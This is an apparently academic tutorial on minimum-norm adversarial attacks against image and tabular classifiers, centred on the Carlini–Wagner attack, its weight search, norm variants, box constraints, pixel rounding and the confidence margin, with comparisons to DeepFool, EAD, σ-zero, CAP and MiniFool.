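Carlini and Wagner call the constrained and relaxed problems equivalent, in the sense that both have the same optimal solution for some c > 0. Vakanski (2024) says in the lecture slides *Evasion Attacks against White-box Machine Learning Models* that the two problems are not identical and that the relaxed problem only approximates the original. Which description is right depends on f and on whether the optimiser finds the global minimum.

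With the hinge loss, the relaxed problem gives the wrong answer if a perturbation that leaves the label unchanged is short enough to have a lower total than the true solution. Let D* be the smallest distance of any successful perturbation. An unsuccessful perturbation with distance D and loss f has a total of D + cf, which is at least D* only if c is at least (D* − D)/f. For example, if D* is 0.04 and an unsuccessful perturbation has distance 0.01 and loss 0.1, then c must be at least 0.03/0.1 = 0.3. If one finite c is large enough for every unsuccessful perturbation, the penalty is exact for that c and every larger one.

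No such c exists if the margin flattens out just as it reaches zero. For example, if the input is a single number, the squared distance is t² and the margin is (1 − t)³, then the boundary is at t = 1. The optimum is at t = 0.92 when c = 100 and at t = 0.99 when c = 10,000. It doesn't reach the boundary for any c, because increasing t barely reduces the margin when t is close to 1.

This problem does not arise with ReLU networks. Their logits are piecewise linear with finitely many pieces, so the margin cannot level off gradually, and if an adversarial example exists, some finite c makes the hinge an exact penalty. Carlini and Wagner's claim is therefore correct for f6 on the networks they attacked, if a tie counts as a success, though the required c could be enormous.

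Without the hinge, the claim can fail even on a piecewise linear margin. Suppose the margin in the two-pixel example falls as before until the boundary at 0.2, then drops ten times as fast, reaching −5 at distance 0.3 and staying there. The plain Lagrangian is t² + c·m(t), where m(t) is the margin at distance t. For c below about 0.015, its minimum lies within 0.04 of the original image and the attack fails. Just above 0.015, the minimum jumps to 0.3 because the large negative margin there outweighs the extra distance. No value of c gives 0.2. For any c, the minimum of the Lagrangian is a lower bound on the true squared distance, but the best such bound is 0.014 and the true value is 0.04, a difference called a duality gap. Cross-entropy and the softplus objective also keep falling past the boundary, so they can fail in the same way. With the hinge restored, any c of at least 0.08 gives 0.2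 again.

All of this concerns global minima, but gradient descent is only guaranteed to find a local one. It may stop where the gradients of the distance and the loss cancel, without crossing the decision boundary, even if it could have crossed elsewhere. Tabacof and Valle point out that the untargeted problem is non-convex even for a linear model. With several wrong classes, the misclassified region is a union of half-spaces, and the midpoint between two adversarial examples assigned to different wrong classes may be classified correctly. Fixing the target class removes this difficulty for a linear model but not for a deep network. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, add that optimising the multiplier directly (the dual problem) may be intractable or unstable when the problem is non-convex.

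To deal with local minima, Carlini and Wagner run gradient descent from multiple random starting points. They draw these points from a ball around the original image, whose radius is the distance from that image to the closest adversarial example found so far.

### Why a large weight still does harm

Even if every sufficiently large c is exact, a large c can make gradient descent overshoot the boundary. In the two-pixel example, suppose plain gradient descent starts from the original image with c = 8 and a learning rate, the factor that multiplies each gradient, of 0.01. The gradient of the squared distance is zero there. The loss term has gradient 8 × (3, 4) = (24, 32), whose length is 40, so the first step moves the image 0.4, twice the distance to the boundary. With c = 0.1, the same step would move it 0.005.

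On a straight boundary, the overshoot is temporary. Past the boundary, only the distance term has a gradient, and each step shortens δ by 2%. After 34 of these steps, the distance is 0.201. The next step takes the image back over the boundary, and the loss term then moves it forward by another 0.4. If the attack keeps the closest successful image, the overshoot has almost no effect on the result. In a deep network, however, the loss term moves the image along the gradient at the original image and the distance term moves it straight back, so the attack returns to the boundary along that direction even if the nearest boundary point lies in another.

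Adam makes the jump smaller by dividing each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so its first move is about 0.01 per coordinate whatever c is. But c still affects the direction of later steps. Close to the boundary in the example, the loss gradient at c = 8 has length 40, while the distance gradient has length 0.4. This imbalance produces the same greedy descent that an oversized weight causes with raw probabilities.

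### Searching for the weight

The smallest c that works is thus a sensible target, and a binary search can find it if success is monotone, meaning that whenever one c succeeds, all larger ones do too. For exact minimisers this is easy to prove. Let the best perturbation at weight c₁ have distance D₁ and loss f₁, and let the best one at a larger weight c₂ have D₂ and f₂. Since each is optimal at its own weight,

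D₁ + c₁f₁ ≤ D₂ + c₁f₂
D₂ + c₂f₂ ≤ D₁ + c₂f₁.

Adding these and cancelling the distances gives (c₂ − c₁)(f₂ − f₁) ≤ 0, so f₂ is no larger than f₁. Gradient descent can break the rule by getting stuck at one weight and not at a smaller one, so a careful implementation remembers every success instead of trusting the last run:

1. Start from a small c, such as 0.01, with a lower bound of 0 and no upper bound.
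2. Run gradient descent on D + c·f for a fixed number of iterations. Whenever the current image has the wanted label and is closer than any earlier success, store it.
3. If the run produced a success, make c the upper bound. If it didn't, make c the lower bound.
4. Double c if there is no upper bound yet. Otherwise move to the midpoint of the two bounds.
5. After a set number of rounds, return the stored image.

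Tabacof and Valle's version doubles C until the attack succeeds, then bisects between zero and that value until the interval is smaller than the starting value. Each L-BFGS run begins from the previous solution to save time. (Setting the lower bound back to zero wastes a round, since the first midpoint is normally the value that has just failed.)

In the two-pixel example, the search for c fails at 0.015, 0.03 and 0.06 and succeeds at 0.12. An exact optimiser would already find the right answer, 0.2, at c = 0.12, so further bisection would not improve it. Bisection is useful only because real optimisers do worse when c is too large.

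### How much the weight matters

Carlini and Wagner measured the effect of c, the weight on the loss, by running the f6 attack on MNIST with fixed values from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 and always succeeded when it was above 1, but the average distance grew as c increased beyond 1. With a perfect optimiser, the distance would stay constant in that range, because the hinge loss gives the same optimum for every c that is large enough. The increase therefore measures how much worse gradient descent does when c is too large.

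They also checked the rule of taking the smallest successful c. The distance it gave was within 5% of optimal on 70% of instances and within 30% on 98%. "Optimal" here means the distance found with the best c for that instance, so these percentages don't measure how far the attack is from the true minimum even with that c.

The search is necessary because the best weight varies too much between images for a single value to work well across the whole dataset. In their paper on the DDN attack, Rony and colleagues recorded the best weight that Carlini and Wagner's attack found for each MNIST image. The weights ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32), and were often higher for networks trained on adversarial examples than for ordinary networks.

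The linear case suggests why the range is so wide. With squared L2 distance, the multiplier is twice the margin divided by the squared length of the margin's gradient. In the two-pixel example, this is 2 × 1/25 = 0.08. An image whose margin falls ten times as steeply therefore needs a weight a hundred times smaller. Adversarial training tends to make the margin fall more gently, which is consistent with the higher weights on those networks.

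Rony and colleagues also tested Carlini and Wagner's attack with only 100 iterations in total, either all at one fixed c or split into four search rounds of 25. They tuned the learning rate and the starting c for each dataset. The results below are for targeted attacks on MNIST, counting only the hardest target class for each image.

| Search | Success rate | Mean L2 distance of successes |
|---|---|---|
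| Fixed c, 100 iterations | 31.7% | 2.61 |
| 4 rounds of 25 iterations | 69.9% | 5.01 |
| 9 rounds of up to 10,000 iterations | 100% | 2.54 |

The fixed weight failed on two thirds of the hard cases, and its mean distance excludes those failures. The short search found more than twice as many adversarial examples, but 25 iterations were too few to bring them close to the original. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, where every setting succeeded on all images, the mean distance was 0.99 with the fixed weight and 0.47 with the full search. Part of that difference comes from the extra iterations, so it does not isolate the effect of the search.

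### The L2 results against DeepFool

Carlini and Wagner compared their L2 attack with their reimplementation of DeepFool, a linear-approximation attack. Because DeepFool is untargeted, they ran their attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with every wrong class as the target and kept the easiest. On ImageNet, they sampled 100 target classes. Two years later, Rony and colleagues compared the untargeted form of the attack with the DeepFool implementation in Foolbox, a widely used attack library.

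| Comparison | Carlini–Wagner, mean L2 | DeepFool, mean L2 | DeepFool success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 | 100% |
| 2016, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 100% |
| 2016, ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 | 100% |
| 2018, MNIST | 1.40 | 1.97 | 75.4% |
| 2018, CIFAR-10, small network | 0.154 | 0.180 | 99.7% |
| 2018, CIFAR-10, wide network | 0.134 | 0.509 | 99.3% |
| 2018, ImageNet | 0.469 | 0.380 | 98.5% |

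Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image in all seven comparisons. In the 2016 results, its perturbations were shorter by a factor of 1.6 on MNIST, 5 on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on ImageNet. The paper's claim that its L0 and L2 attacks achieve distortion 2 to 10 times lower than the best earlier attacks slightly overstates the L2 improvement on MNIST.

The rerun narrows the fivefold gap on CIFAR-10 to about 17% on a network of the same design. The distances found by Carlini and Wagner's attack barely differed between the two studies, so most of the change is in DeepFool's results. One possible cause is a weak reimplementation of DeepFool in 2016. But on the wide network, the same Foolbox code did nearly four times worse than Carlini and Wagner's attack, so DeepFool's performance also seems to depend heavily on the network.

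On ImageNet the order reversed: DeepFool found smaller perturbations on average, and its median was also lower, at 0.27 against 0.40. The median counts failed attacks as very large perturbations, so the 1.5% of attacks that failed don't explain the result. DeepFool used an average of 41 gradient computations, compared with 21,309 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The penalty method is more dependable across networks, but it doesn't always find smaller perturbations, even with far more computation.

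The amount of computation Carlini and Wagner's attack needs has counted against it in later benchmarks. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues gave every attack 2,000 queries per image, counting each forward or backward pass as one. Most implementations of Carlini and Wagner's attack default to 10,000 steps for each of several values of c, so the benchmark had to fit the whole search into a much smaller budget. Some versions also compute the gradients of the two logits separately, which takes two backward passes per step instead of one. None of the implementations reached the top five L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, where DDN came first. The ranking is good evidence of how the attack performs on a small budget, but it doesn't test the objective with a full search.

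### Library defaults

Two evaluators who both report "the Carlini–Wagner attack" may have run very different searches. The settings below come from papers and from library code.

| Implementation | Search for the weight | Iterations per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's comparison of objectives | 20 rounds | 10,000 |
| Rony and colleagues' PyTorch port | 9 rounds, starting at 0.01 | up to 10,000 |
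| Tabacof and Valle's L-BFGS | doubling, then bisection | up to 150 |
| MindArmour's L-BFGS | 30 rounds | 150 |
| Torchattacks' Carlini–Wagner | none, c = 1 | 50 |

The MindArmour row is from an old release, documented in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.lbfgs*, which cites Tabacof and Valle's paper as its reference.

Torchattacks, a PyTorch library, leaves out the search for the weight c because it takes too long. Its documentation warns that the default c rarely yields adversarial images and recommends a higher value such as 1, although 1 is already the default. When the attack fails, the function returns the original image, which an evaluation script will count as a correct classification. The best c on MNIST can be as high as 32, so some of those failures will occur because c is too low, not because the network is robust.

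Other quirks in the code can make a network look more robust than it is. With the default number of steps, the code checks the batch's total cost every five steps and stops if it has risen since the last check, so the result for one image can depend on which others share its batch. The code also finds the strongest rival's logit by setting the true class's logit to zero and taking the maximum over all classes, and it isolates the true class's logit in a similar way. This works while the relevant logits are positive. If the true class has a logit of −1 and every rival is lower, both maxima are zero, so the loss is zero and has no gradient even though the network still classifies the image correctly. Setting the excluded logits to minus infinity is safer.

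Default settings also distort the results of other attacks. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) score attacks by how close they come to the best perturbations found by any tested method, with 100% meaning a match. On CIFAR-10 under L1, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in the ART library. The earlier *AttackBench* paper attributes this gap to ART's default of five random starts, compared with AdvLib's one, because the extra starts use up the query budget before the attack can try smaller perturbations. On ImageNet under L2, AdvLib's version scored 95.9% and the original code 36.2%. AdvLib defaults to the DLR loss, whereas the original code used cross-entropy.

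## Pixel norms and valid-image constraints

Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack penalizes squared L2 distance, whose gradient, 2δ, pulls every pixel back towards its original value in proportion to how far the pixel has moved. The gradients of the other three norms don't have this property.

| Distance | Gradient for one entry δᵢ |
|---|---|
| Squared L2 | 2δᵢ |
| L∞ | 1 or −1 for the largest entry, 0 for the rest |
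| L1 | 1 or −1 away from zero, undefined at zero |
| L0 | 0 away from zero, undefined at zero |

Scionis and colleagues point out that a model that resists dense perturbations may be much weaker against sparse ones, so evaluators need a search suited to each norm rather than an L2 attack alone.

### L∞: penalising every large change

Carlini and Wagner got very poor results with the obvious L∞ attack, which minimises ‖δ‖∞ + c·f. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less, the norm penalises only the larger change. The next step reduces that change, while the c·f term increases the other. The second pixel now has the larger change, so the following step reduces it and increases the first.

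The two-pixel example behaves this way with c = 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.01. The first step darkens the pixels by 0.006 and 0.008. The next three steps bring the changes to (0.012, 0.006), (0.008, 0.014) and (0.014, 0.012). The search still moves slowly towards the boundary with two pixels, but in an image with thousands, each step restrains only one pixel's change while all the others grow.

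Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on everything above a threshold τ:

Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The loss penalizes all changes above a threshold τ at once, so reducing one doesn't let another grow. The threshold starts at 1, which no change can exceed. If every change ends the round below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and starts the next round from the current solution. Otherwise it stops. The weight c starts very low and doubles until the attack succeeds.

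(The printed formula has δᵢ instead of |δᵢ|, which would put no penalty on darkening a pixel. In the two-pixel example both pixels get darker, so the penalty would always be zero.)

The smallest L∞ perturbation in that example is about 0.143. After 18 reductions τ is 0.150, which the attack can still satisfy, but after 19 it is 0.135, which is too small. Each reduction lowers τ by 10%, so the last threshold that works can be up to 11% above the true minimum, even with a perfect optimiser.

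Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack improved modestly on earlier ones. With random target classes, its average distance was 0.16 on MNIST and 0.013 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.19 and 0.014 for an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method. The older method did better for the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, at 0.0078 compared with 0.0092, although Carlini and Wagner write that their attacks found closer examples on every dataset and metric.

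### L0: freezing pixels

The L0 count gives gradient descent nothing to follow, because a small adjustment to a pixel that has already changed leaves the count the same. Carlini and Wagner therefore use their L2 attack to decide which pixels to leave alone:

1. Allow every pixel to change, and run the L2 attack to get a successful δ.
2. Compute the gradient g of f at x + δ, and score each pixel by gᵢ·δᵢ, which estimates how much its change contributed to lowering f.
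3. Freeze the pixel that contributed least at its original value.
4. Run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution. Stop when it fails.

The score matters. Freezing the pixel with the smallest change, regardless of the gradient, gave perturbations with 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

As printed, the rule freezes the wrong pixel, the one with the lowest gᵢ·δᵢ. A useful change lowers f, so its product is negative. In the two-pixel example, the L2 solution (−0.12, −0.16) gives products of −0.36 and −0.64, so the rule freezes the second pixel, which contributed most. Choosing the lowest absolute value fixes this. The gradient also has to come from the margin without its hinge, because the hinge has zero gradient once the attack has succeeded. With both corrections, the attack freezes the first pixel and darkens the second by 0.25, which is an L0 minimum.

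The result is minimal in the sense that the attack could not freeze another pixel and still succeed. A smaller set of pixels might also work, because the attack never unfreezes a pixel. Still, it changed far fewer pixels than JSMA, an older greedy attack that starts with no pixels and adds them in pairs. With random targets, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed an average of 16 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, while the better of two JSMA versions changed 45 and 58. JSMA could not run on ImageNet because there were too many pixel pairs.

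### L0: smoothing the count

Freezing pixels one at a time requires many L2 attacks in sequence. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, instead replace the count with a function that has a gradient:

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 of a changed input, 0.1 as 0.91 and 0.01 as 0.09. As σ shrinks, the sum approaches the true count of changed inputs. The gradient that pushes a change towards zero is strongest for changes of about 0.018 and weakens on either side. Large changes can therefore grow with almost no added penalty, as they should under L0, but tiny ones can remain because the gradient vanishes at zero.

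The attack minimises the total of three terms: this sum divided by the number of inputs, a hinge on the score margin, and a constant 1 if the label is still correct. The first term is below 1, so every misclassified image has a lower total than every correctly classified one, and the objective needs no weight c. The constant has no gradient, so it ranks candidates but does not help the search find them.

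Each iteration has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
2. Move against it by the step size, which starts at 1, and clip the image to the valid range.
3. Set every change smaller than a sparsity threshold, initially 0.3, to exactly zero.
4. Shorten the step size according to a fixed schedule.
5. Raise the threshold slightly if the image is misclassified, and lower it if not. Store the image if it is the sparsest success so far.

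While the label is correct, most of the gradient comes from the hinge. Once the label changes, only the smoothed count has a gradient. Dividing the count by the number of inputs makes this gradient tiny, but step 1 rescales it to full size. The attack therefore alternates between crossing the decision boundary and removing changes.

Cinà and colleagues removed parts of the attack in turn on two CIFAR-10 networks, where an image has 3,072 inputs. The full attack changed a median of 32 inputs on one network and 20 on the other. Without the threshold step, the medians were 3,070 and 3,068, so the smoothed count alone does not produce sparse perturbations. Without gradient rescaling, they were 65 and 46. Fixing the threshold at its starting value gave 32 and 21, almost the same as adapting it, although Cinà and colleagues call all the components essential. These figures count each colour channel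 separately, so they are not comparable with Carlini and Wagner's pixel counts.

### L1: shrinking small changes to zero

L1 also favours sparse perturbations. The gradient of squared L2 shrinks as a change gets smaller, so it rarely removes the change completely, whereas the gradient of L1 is as large for a change of 0.001 as for one of 0.5. However, L1 is not differentiable at zero, and ordinary gradient descent tends to step back and forth across zero without reaching it exactly.

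Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, handle the kink separately. Their elastic-net attack minimises

c·f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

where f is Carlini and Wagner's hinge on the logits and β weights the L1 distance. Setting β to zero gives back the L2 attack. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the two terms other than the L1 penalty and then applies a shrinkage step to each pixel:

- If the pixel is within β of its original value, reset it to that value.
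- Otherwise, move it towards the original value by β and clip the result to between 0 and 1.

With β = 0.001, a pixel that started at 0.5 and reached 0.5006 returns to 0.5, while one that reached 0.52 moves back to 0.519. The full attack adds momentum and searches for c in the usual way.

β has a different meaning in the printed shrinkage step than in the objective. The standard algorithm shrinks by β times the step size, because it also multiplies the gradient part of the update by the step size, but Chen and colleagues shrink by β itself. With their initial step size of 0.01, the iteration behaves as though the L1 weight were 100β, and the multiple grows as the step size decays.

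Raising β has the intended effect all the same. These are their MNIST averages for random targets:

| β | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.6 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| 0.001 | 17.4 | 2.00 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 13.6 | 2.40 | 0.85 |

The total change falls by 40%, while the largest change to a single pixel rises by two thirds. Both differences are larger on ImageNet. When the attack kept the successful example with the smallest L1 distance, the average L1 distance was 41, compared with 232 for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, but the L∞ distance was 0.29 instead of 0.03. Too much shrinkage can increase the L1 distance. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.005 to 0.05 under the same selection rule increased the average from 5.2 to 6.6.

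### Keeping pixels between 0 and 1

All these attacks must also keep each pixel between 0 and 1, a requirement called a box constraint. Unlike L-BFGS, Adam can't enforce it directly, so Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of adding it.

**Projection** clips the image after every step. This can interfere with optimisers such as Adam that carry information from one step to the next, because clipping moves the image without updating the optimiser's running averages.

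**Clipping inside the objective** leaves the variable unrestricted and replaces f(x + δ) with f(clip(x + δ)). If a pixel's variable reaches 1.3, the network receives 1.0, and it still receives 1.0 if the variable drops to 1.2. The gradient of f for that pixel is therefore zero, so f can't push the pixel back into range, even when a darker value would help. The distance term can still do so if it uses the unclipped δ, as in the printed formula.

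**The tanh change of variables** writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimises w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid pixel. Carlini and Wagner describe this as a smoothed form of clipping that avoids the flat regions, but the slope still becomes very small near the limits. The slope at pixel value p is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for mid-grey and about 0.002 at p = 0.999. A pixel that is exactly black or white would need an infinite w, so the code has to widen the range slightly.

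The mean L2 distances for f6 on MNIST were:

| Target class | Projection | Clipping in the objective | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.95 | 2.18 | 1.94 |
| Random | 3.41 | 4.11 | 3.47 |
| Hardest | 5.89 | 7.50 | 6.03 |

All nine settings succeeded on every instance. For random targets, clipping inside the objective produced perturbations about 21% larger than projection did, while tanh's were within 2% of projection's. These results show no sign of the feared problem with combining projection and Adam. Carlini and Wagner still chose tanh for their L2 attack, whereas EAD and σ-zero clip after each step.

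Clipping also suits sparse attacks because it leaves δ available for a shrinkage or threshold step. Chen and colleagues also tried their L1 objective with tanh and Adam. On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 lowered the average L1 distance only from 22.5 to 22.3, compared with 13.6 for EAD at β = 0.01. They concluded that the tanh version is insensitive to β, but the comparison is uneven because EAD's effective L1 weight is at least 100 times the stated β. A fairer match for tanh at β = 0.01 is EAD at β = 0.0001, which averaged 21.0. This reduces EAD's advantage from 8.7 to 1.3.

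### Rounding to 256 levels

Standard image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If an attack treats pixels as continuous, saving its output rounds each value to the nearest multiple of 1/255 (about 0.0039) on a 0-to-1 scale. If the original value was already a multiple of 1/255, rounding erases any change smaller than half a level, about 0.002.

Minimal perturbations can easily be that small. Carlini and Wagner's untargeted ImageNet perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.32, and each image had 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly, would change each value by about 0.0006, and rounding would restore the original image exactly. Real perturbations are uneven, so rounding removes only part of them. A fast gradient sign perturbation with ε = 0.1 moves each value by about 25 levels, so rounding rarely matters.

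Rounding can also undo an attack without erasing the perturbation, because a minimal adversarial example lies at the decision boundary. In the two-pixel example, the closest boundary point is (0.38, 0.34), or (96.9, 86.7) on the 255 scale. It rounds to (97, 87), where the score margin is about 0.006 and the classifier is correct again.

Carlini and Wagner repair such cases with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time to another allowed level. In the example, lowering the first pixel from 97 to 96 brings the margin to −0.006 and raises the L2 distance only from 0.200 to 0.201. Carlini and Wagner report that this search never failed in their attacks, and their success rates account for the rounding.

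On this grid, any nonzero L∞ distance is at least one level. Carlini and Wagner write that they could give an ImageNet image any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. Their average distance for untargeted attacks, 0.004, is about one level. But the average was 0.006 for random targets and 0.01, or about two and a half levels, for the least likely class, so one level was not enough for every label.

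### Constraints from outside images

In other kinds of data, keeping each value within its range may not be enough. A loan application whose debt, income and debt-to-income ratio disagree is invalid even if each number is plausible. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, pose the search as

minimise ½‖δ‖₂²
subject to: gⱼ(x + δ) ≤ bⱼ for every j, and the classifier mislabels x + δ.

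Each gⱼ can be any differentiable function of the inputs. The box constraint is a special case with two inequalities per pixel, xᵢ ≤ 1 and −xᵢ ≤ 0.

The method, CAP, turns each inequality into an equation by adding a slack variable, which measures the gap between the current value and its limit. If a ratio may be at most 0.4 and is currently 0.3, the slack is 0.1. The attack then adds each equation to the objective with its own multiplier and penalty weight, and adjusts both as it runs (an augmented Lagrangian method). If the perturbation keeps violating a constraint, the attack increases that constraint's penalty weight and leaves the other weights unchanged.

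If nobody has written the constraints down, CAP can learn linear ones from data. It looks for a vector v whose inner product with every normal example is close to zero, which reveals a fixed relation among the inputs. The perturbed input's inner product with v must then stay below the average for normal examples plus one standard deviation. This sets only an upper limit, so a large negative value would also pass.

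The table gives success rates, in percent, for attacks with 300 iterations and an L2 perturbation size of at most 0.4. An attack succeeds only if it changes the label and satisfies the constraints. MoEvA2 is a genetic algorithm that accounts for the constraints, while PGD ignores them.

| Data | PGD | MoEvA2 | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 0.0 | 19.4 | 45.2 |
| Network traffic | 2.2 | 63.4 | 83.8 |
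| Medical-device traffic | 12.6 | 95.2 | 97.8 |
| Water treatment plant | 32.8 | 89.0 | 91.2 |
| Water distribution plant | 1.0 | 3.8 | 25.6 |

CAP's lead over MoEvA2, a genetic algorithm, depends on how much computation each method gets. When Nishad and colleagues made MoEvA2's population ten times as large and ran both methods for 625 iterations, MoEvA2 beat CAP on loans, 69.4% to 56.6%, and narrowly on network traffic. MoEvA2 also took about six times as long per iteration as CAP on loans and over 70 times as long on the other data. For the two water plants, CAP used only learned constraints, so its successes there show that the inputs satisfied those constraints, not that a real plant could produce them.

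CAP can also search for a single perturbation that works on many inputs, which is a harder task. On unseen examples, its success rate ranged from 2.9% for loans to 75.4% for medical-device traffic.

Physical measurements suggest a different approach, which is to change the distance instead of adding constraints. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, divide each input's change by its measurement uncertainty, so that a change costs little if the instrument could have produced it by chance. The attack minimises

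(1/N)·Σᵢ (δᵢ / (s·uᵢ))² + p²

where N is the number of inputs, uᵢ is the uncertainty of input i, p is the probability of the originally predicted class, and s scales all the uncertainties together. For a confident prediction, p² starts near 1. A perturbation is therefore worthwhile only if the average squared change is below about one squared scaled uncertainty. If changing the label takes more than that, MiniFool leaves it alone, even though an adversarial example exists farther away. Raising s until the label flips then gives a measure of robustness for each input.

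Flek and colleagues built the attack for IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. An IceCube analysis had found seven candidate tau neutrinos, with 0.5 false detections expected. They assumed a 10% uncertainty in each recorded signal and attacked only nonzero pixels, so the attack could not add light where the sensors recorded none. At s = 1, one of the seven candidates changed class. The other six needed s of about 10, an uncertainty of roughly 100%, which the experiment rules out. In simulations, electron neutrinos misclassified as tau neutrinos typically changed class at s of 1 or less. The result is consistent with one of the seven being a false detection but does not establish it.

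MiniFool discourages implausible values without forbidding them. With 10% uncertainties, a negative signal requires a change of more than ten standard deviations, but the objective averages over tens of thousands of pixels, so a single such change adds little to it. In the simulated event that Flek and colleagues examine in detail, no pixel moved by more than 2.2 standard deviations. They also tested MiniFool on a classifier of particle jets from the Large Hadron Collider, whose inputs include whole-number particle counts. The objective doesn't require those counts to stay whole, so a perturbed jet may have fractional particle counts.

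## Choosing the confidence margin

The confidence margin κ in Carlini and Wagner's final attack moves the cut-off where the logit hinge f6 goes flat. For a target class t, the loss becomes

f(x + δ) = max(zₘₐₓ − zₜ, −κ)

where zₘₐₓ is again the highest logit among the other classes and κ is zero or more. Setting κ = 0 gives back f6. The untargeted form, which Rony and colleagues print next to the targeted one, applies the same floor to the score margin:

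f(x + δ) = max(m(x + δ), −κ).

### What the cut-off does to the gradient

Until the wrong class leads by κ, the gradient of f is the full gradient of the logit difference. Beyond that point f stays at −κ, so only the distance term affects the search, as with f6, and it moves the image back toward the original. The search therefore settles where the lead is about κ, provided the penalty weight c is large enough to outweigh the distance term there.

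In the two-pixel example, the score margin has to fall from 1 to −κ. The margin's gradient has length 5, so the required L2 change is (1 + κ)/5.

| κ | Closest image | L2 distance | Wrong class's probability | Smallest c that reaches κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.38, 0.34) | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | (0.32, 0.26) | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 1 | (0.26, 0.18) | 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2 | (0.14, 0.02) | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.24 |

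The last column, which assumes squared L2 distance, shows that κ limits the wrong class's lead but doesn't guarantee that the lead reaches κ. With κ = 1 and c = 0.1, the search settles at a distance of 0.25, where the wrong class leads by only 0.25. Code that counts any change of label as a success would accept this image and try an even smaller c. To ensure the requested margin, the code has to count a run as successful only when the lead reaches κ.

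Some margins are also impossible to achieve. Turning both pixels black gives the wrong class a lead of 2.5, the largest possible in a valid image, so an attack with κ = 3 fails on an image that is easy to misclassify at κ = 0. The formula stops holding at κ = 2.125, where the second pixel reaches zero. Since κ is in logit units, the same value is harder to reach on a network with small logits.

### Why κ = 0 measures robustness

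The minimum-norm problem requires only that the label change. A positive κ lengthens the perturbation, by κ/5 in the example, and so makes the classifier look more robust than it is. At κ = 1, the measured distance is double the true one. Carlini and Wagner therefore set κ = 0 when they compared their distances with those of earlier attacks.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack*, call minimal-perturbation attacks "zero-confidence" because their results usually lie on the decision boundary. A very small disturbance can restore the correct label, as rounding to whole pixel levels did in the two-pixel example.

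Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, measured how often rounding undoes an attack. They ran published attack code with default settings on 100 ImageNet images and converted the results back to whole-number pixels. The success rate of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack fell from 100% to 10%, and DeepFool's fell from 100% to 23%. The success rate of the iterated fast gradient sign method did not fall when they used its original code, but rounding undid 90% of its successes when they used the Foolbox version, which ends with a binary search back towards the original image. That search places the image next to the boundary, which suggests that the image's position there is why rounding undoes the attack.

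Carlini and Wagner's greedy repair reduces such losses. When Bu and colleagues ran a version of the code that includes it, with the settings recommended for MNIST, far more examples remained adversarial, with no increase in distance. Raising κ also helped but made the perturbations larger. Raising κ did not help ZOO, a related attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs.

### Numerical noise

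A label at the boundary can change even if every pixel stays the same. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions slightly affects the sum, and a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order on each run. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) placed points exactly on the boundary of a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs. In 1,000 identical runs in 64-bit arithmetic, the output varied by about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ in either direction. The label stopped changing between runs once the point was about 0.7 × 10⁻⁹ from the boundary. When the researchers systematically tried different orderings, the label still changed at distances up to 2.4 × 10⁻⁹.

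Those distances are tiny, but they grow as precision falls, and many deployed models run in 16-bit arithmetic. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) reports that the output of 16-bit text classifiers can change depending on the other inputs in the same batch. The label changed for 30.6% of inputs whose two highest probabilities were less than 0.01 apart, and for 0.18% of those whose top two were at least 0.25 apart.

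According to the same paper, a label can flip only if the gap between the top two classes' probabilities is at most twice the largest change in any class's probability, since the top class can fall by at most that change while the runner-up rises by at most the same amount. All 375 flips in the 16-bit tests met this condition. The same argument applies to logits, so if noise never moves a logit by more than η, an adversarial example whose top logit leads by more than 2η keeps its label.

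### A small offset

A small positive κ therefore protects a minimal example from both rounding and noise. In the two-pixel case, rounding moves each pixel by at most half a level, or 1/510, so it changes the score margin by at most 7/510, about 0.0137. With κ = 0.014, the closest image rounds to levels (96, 86), which the classifier still gets wrong. The distance after rounding is 0.204, slightly more than the 0.201 that greedy repair achieves. For a deep network, this worst-case bound is much too cautious because it assumes that the rounding errors in hundreds of thousands of values all reduce the margin at once.

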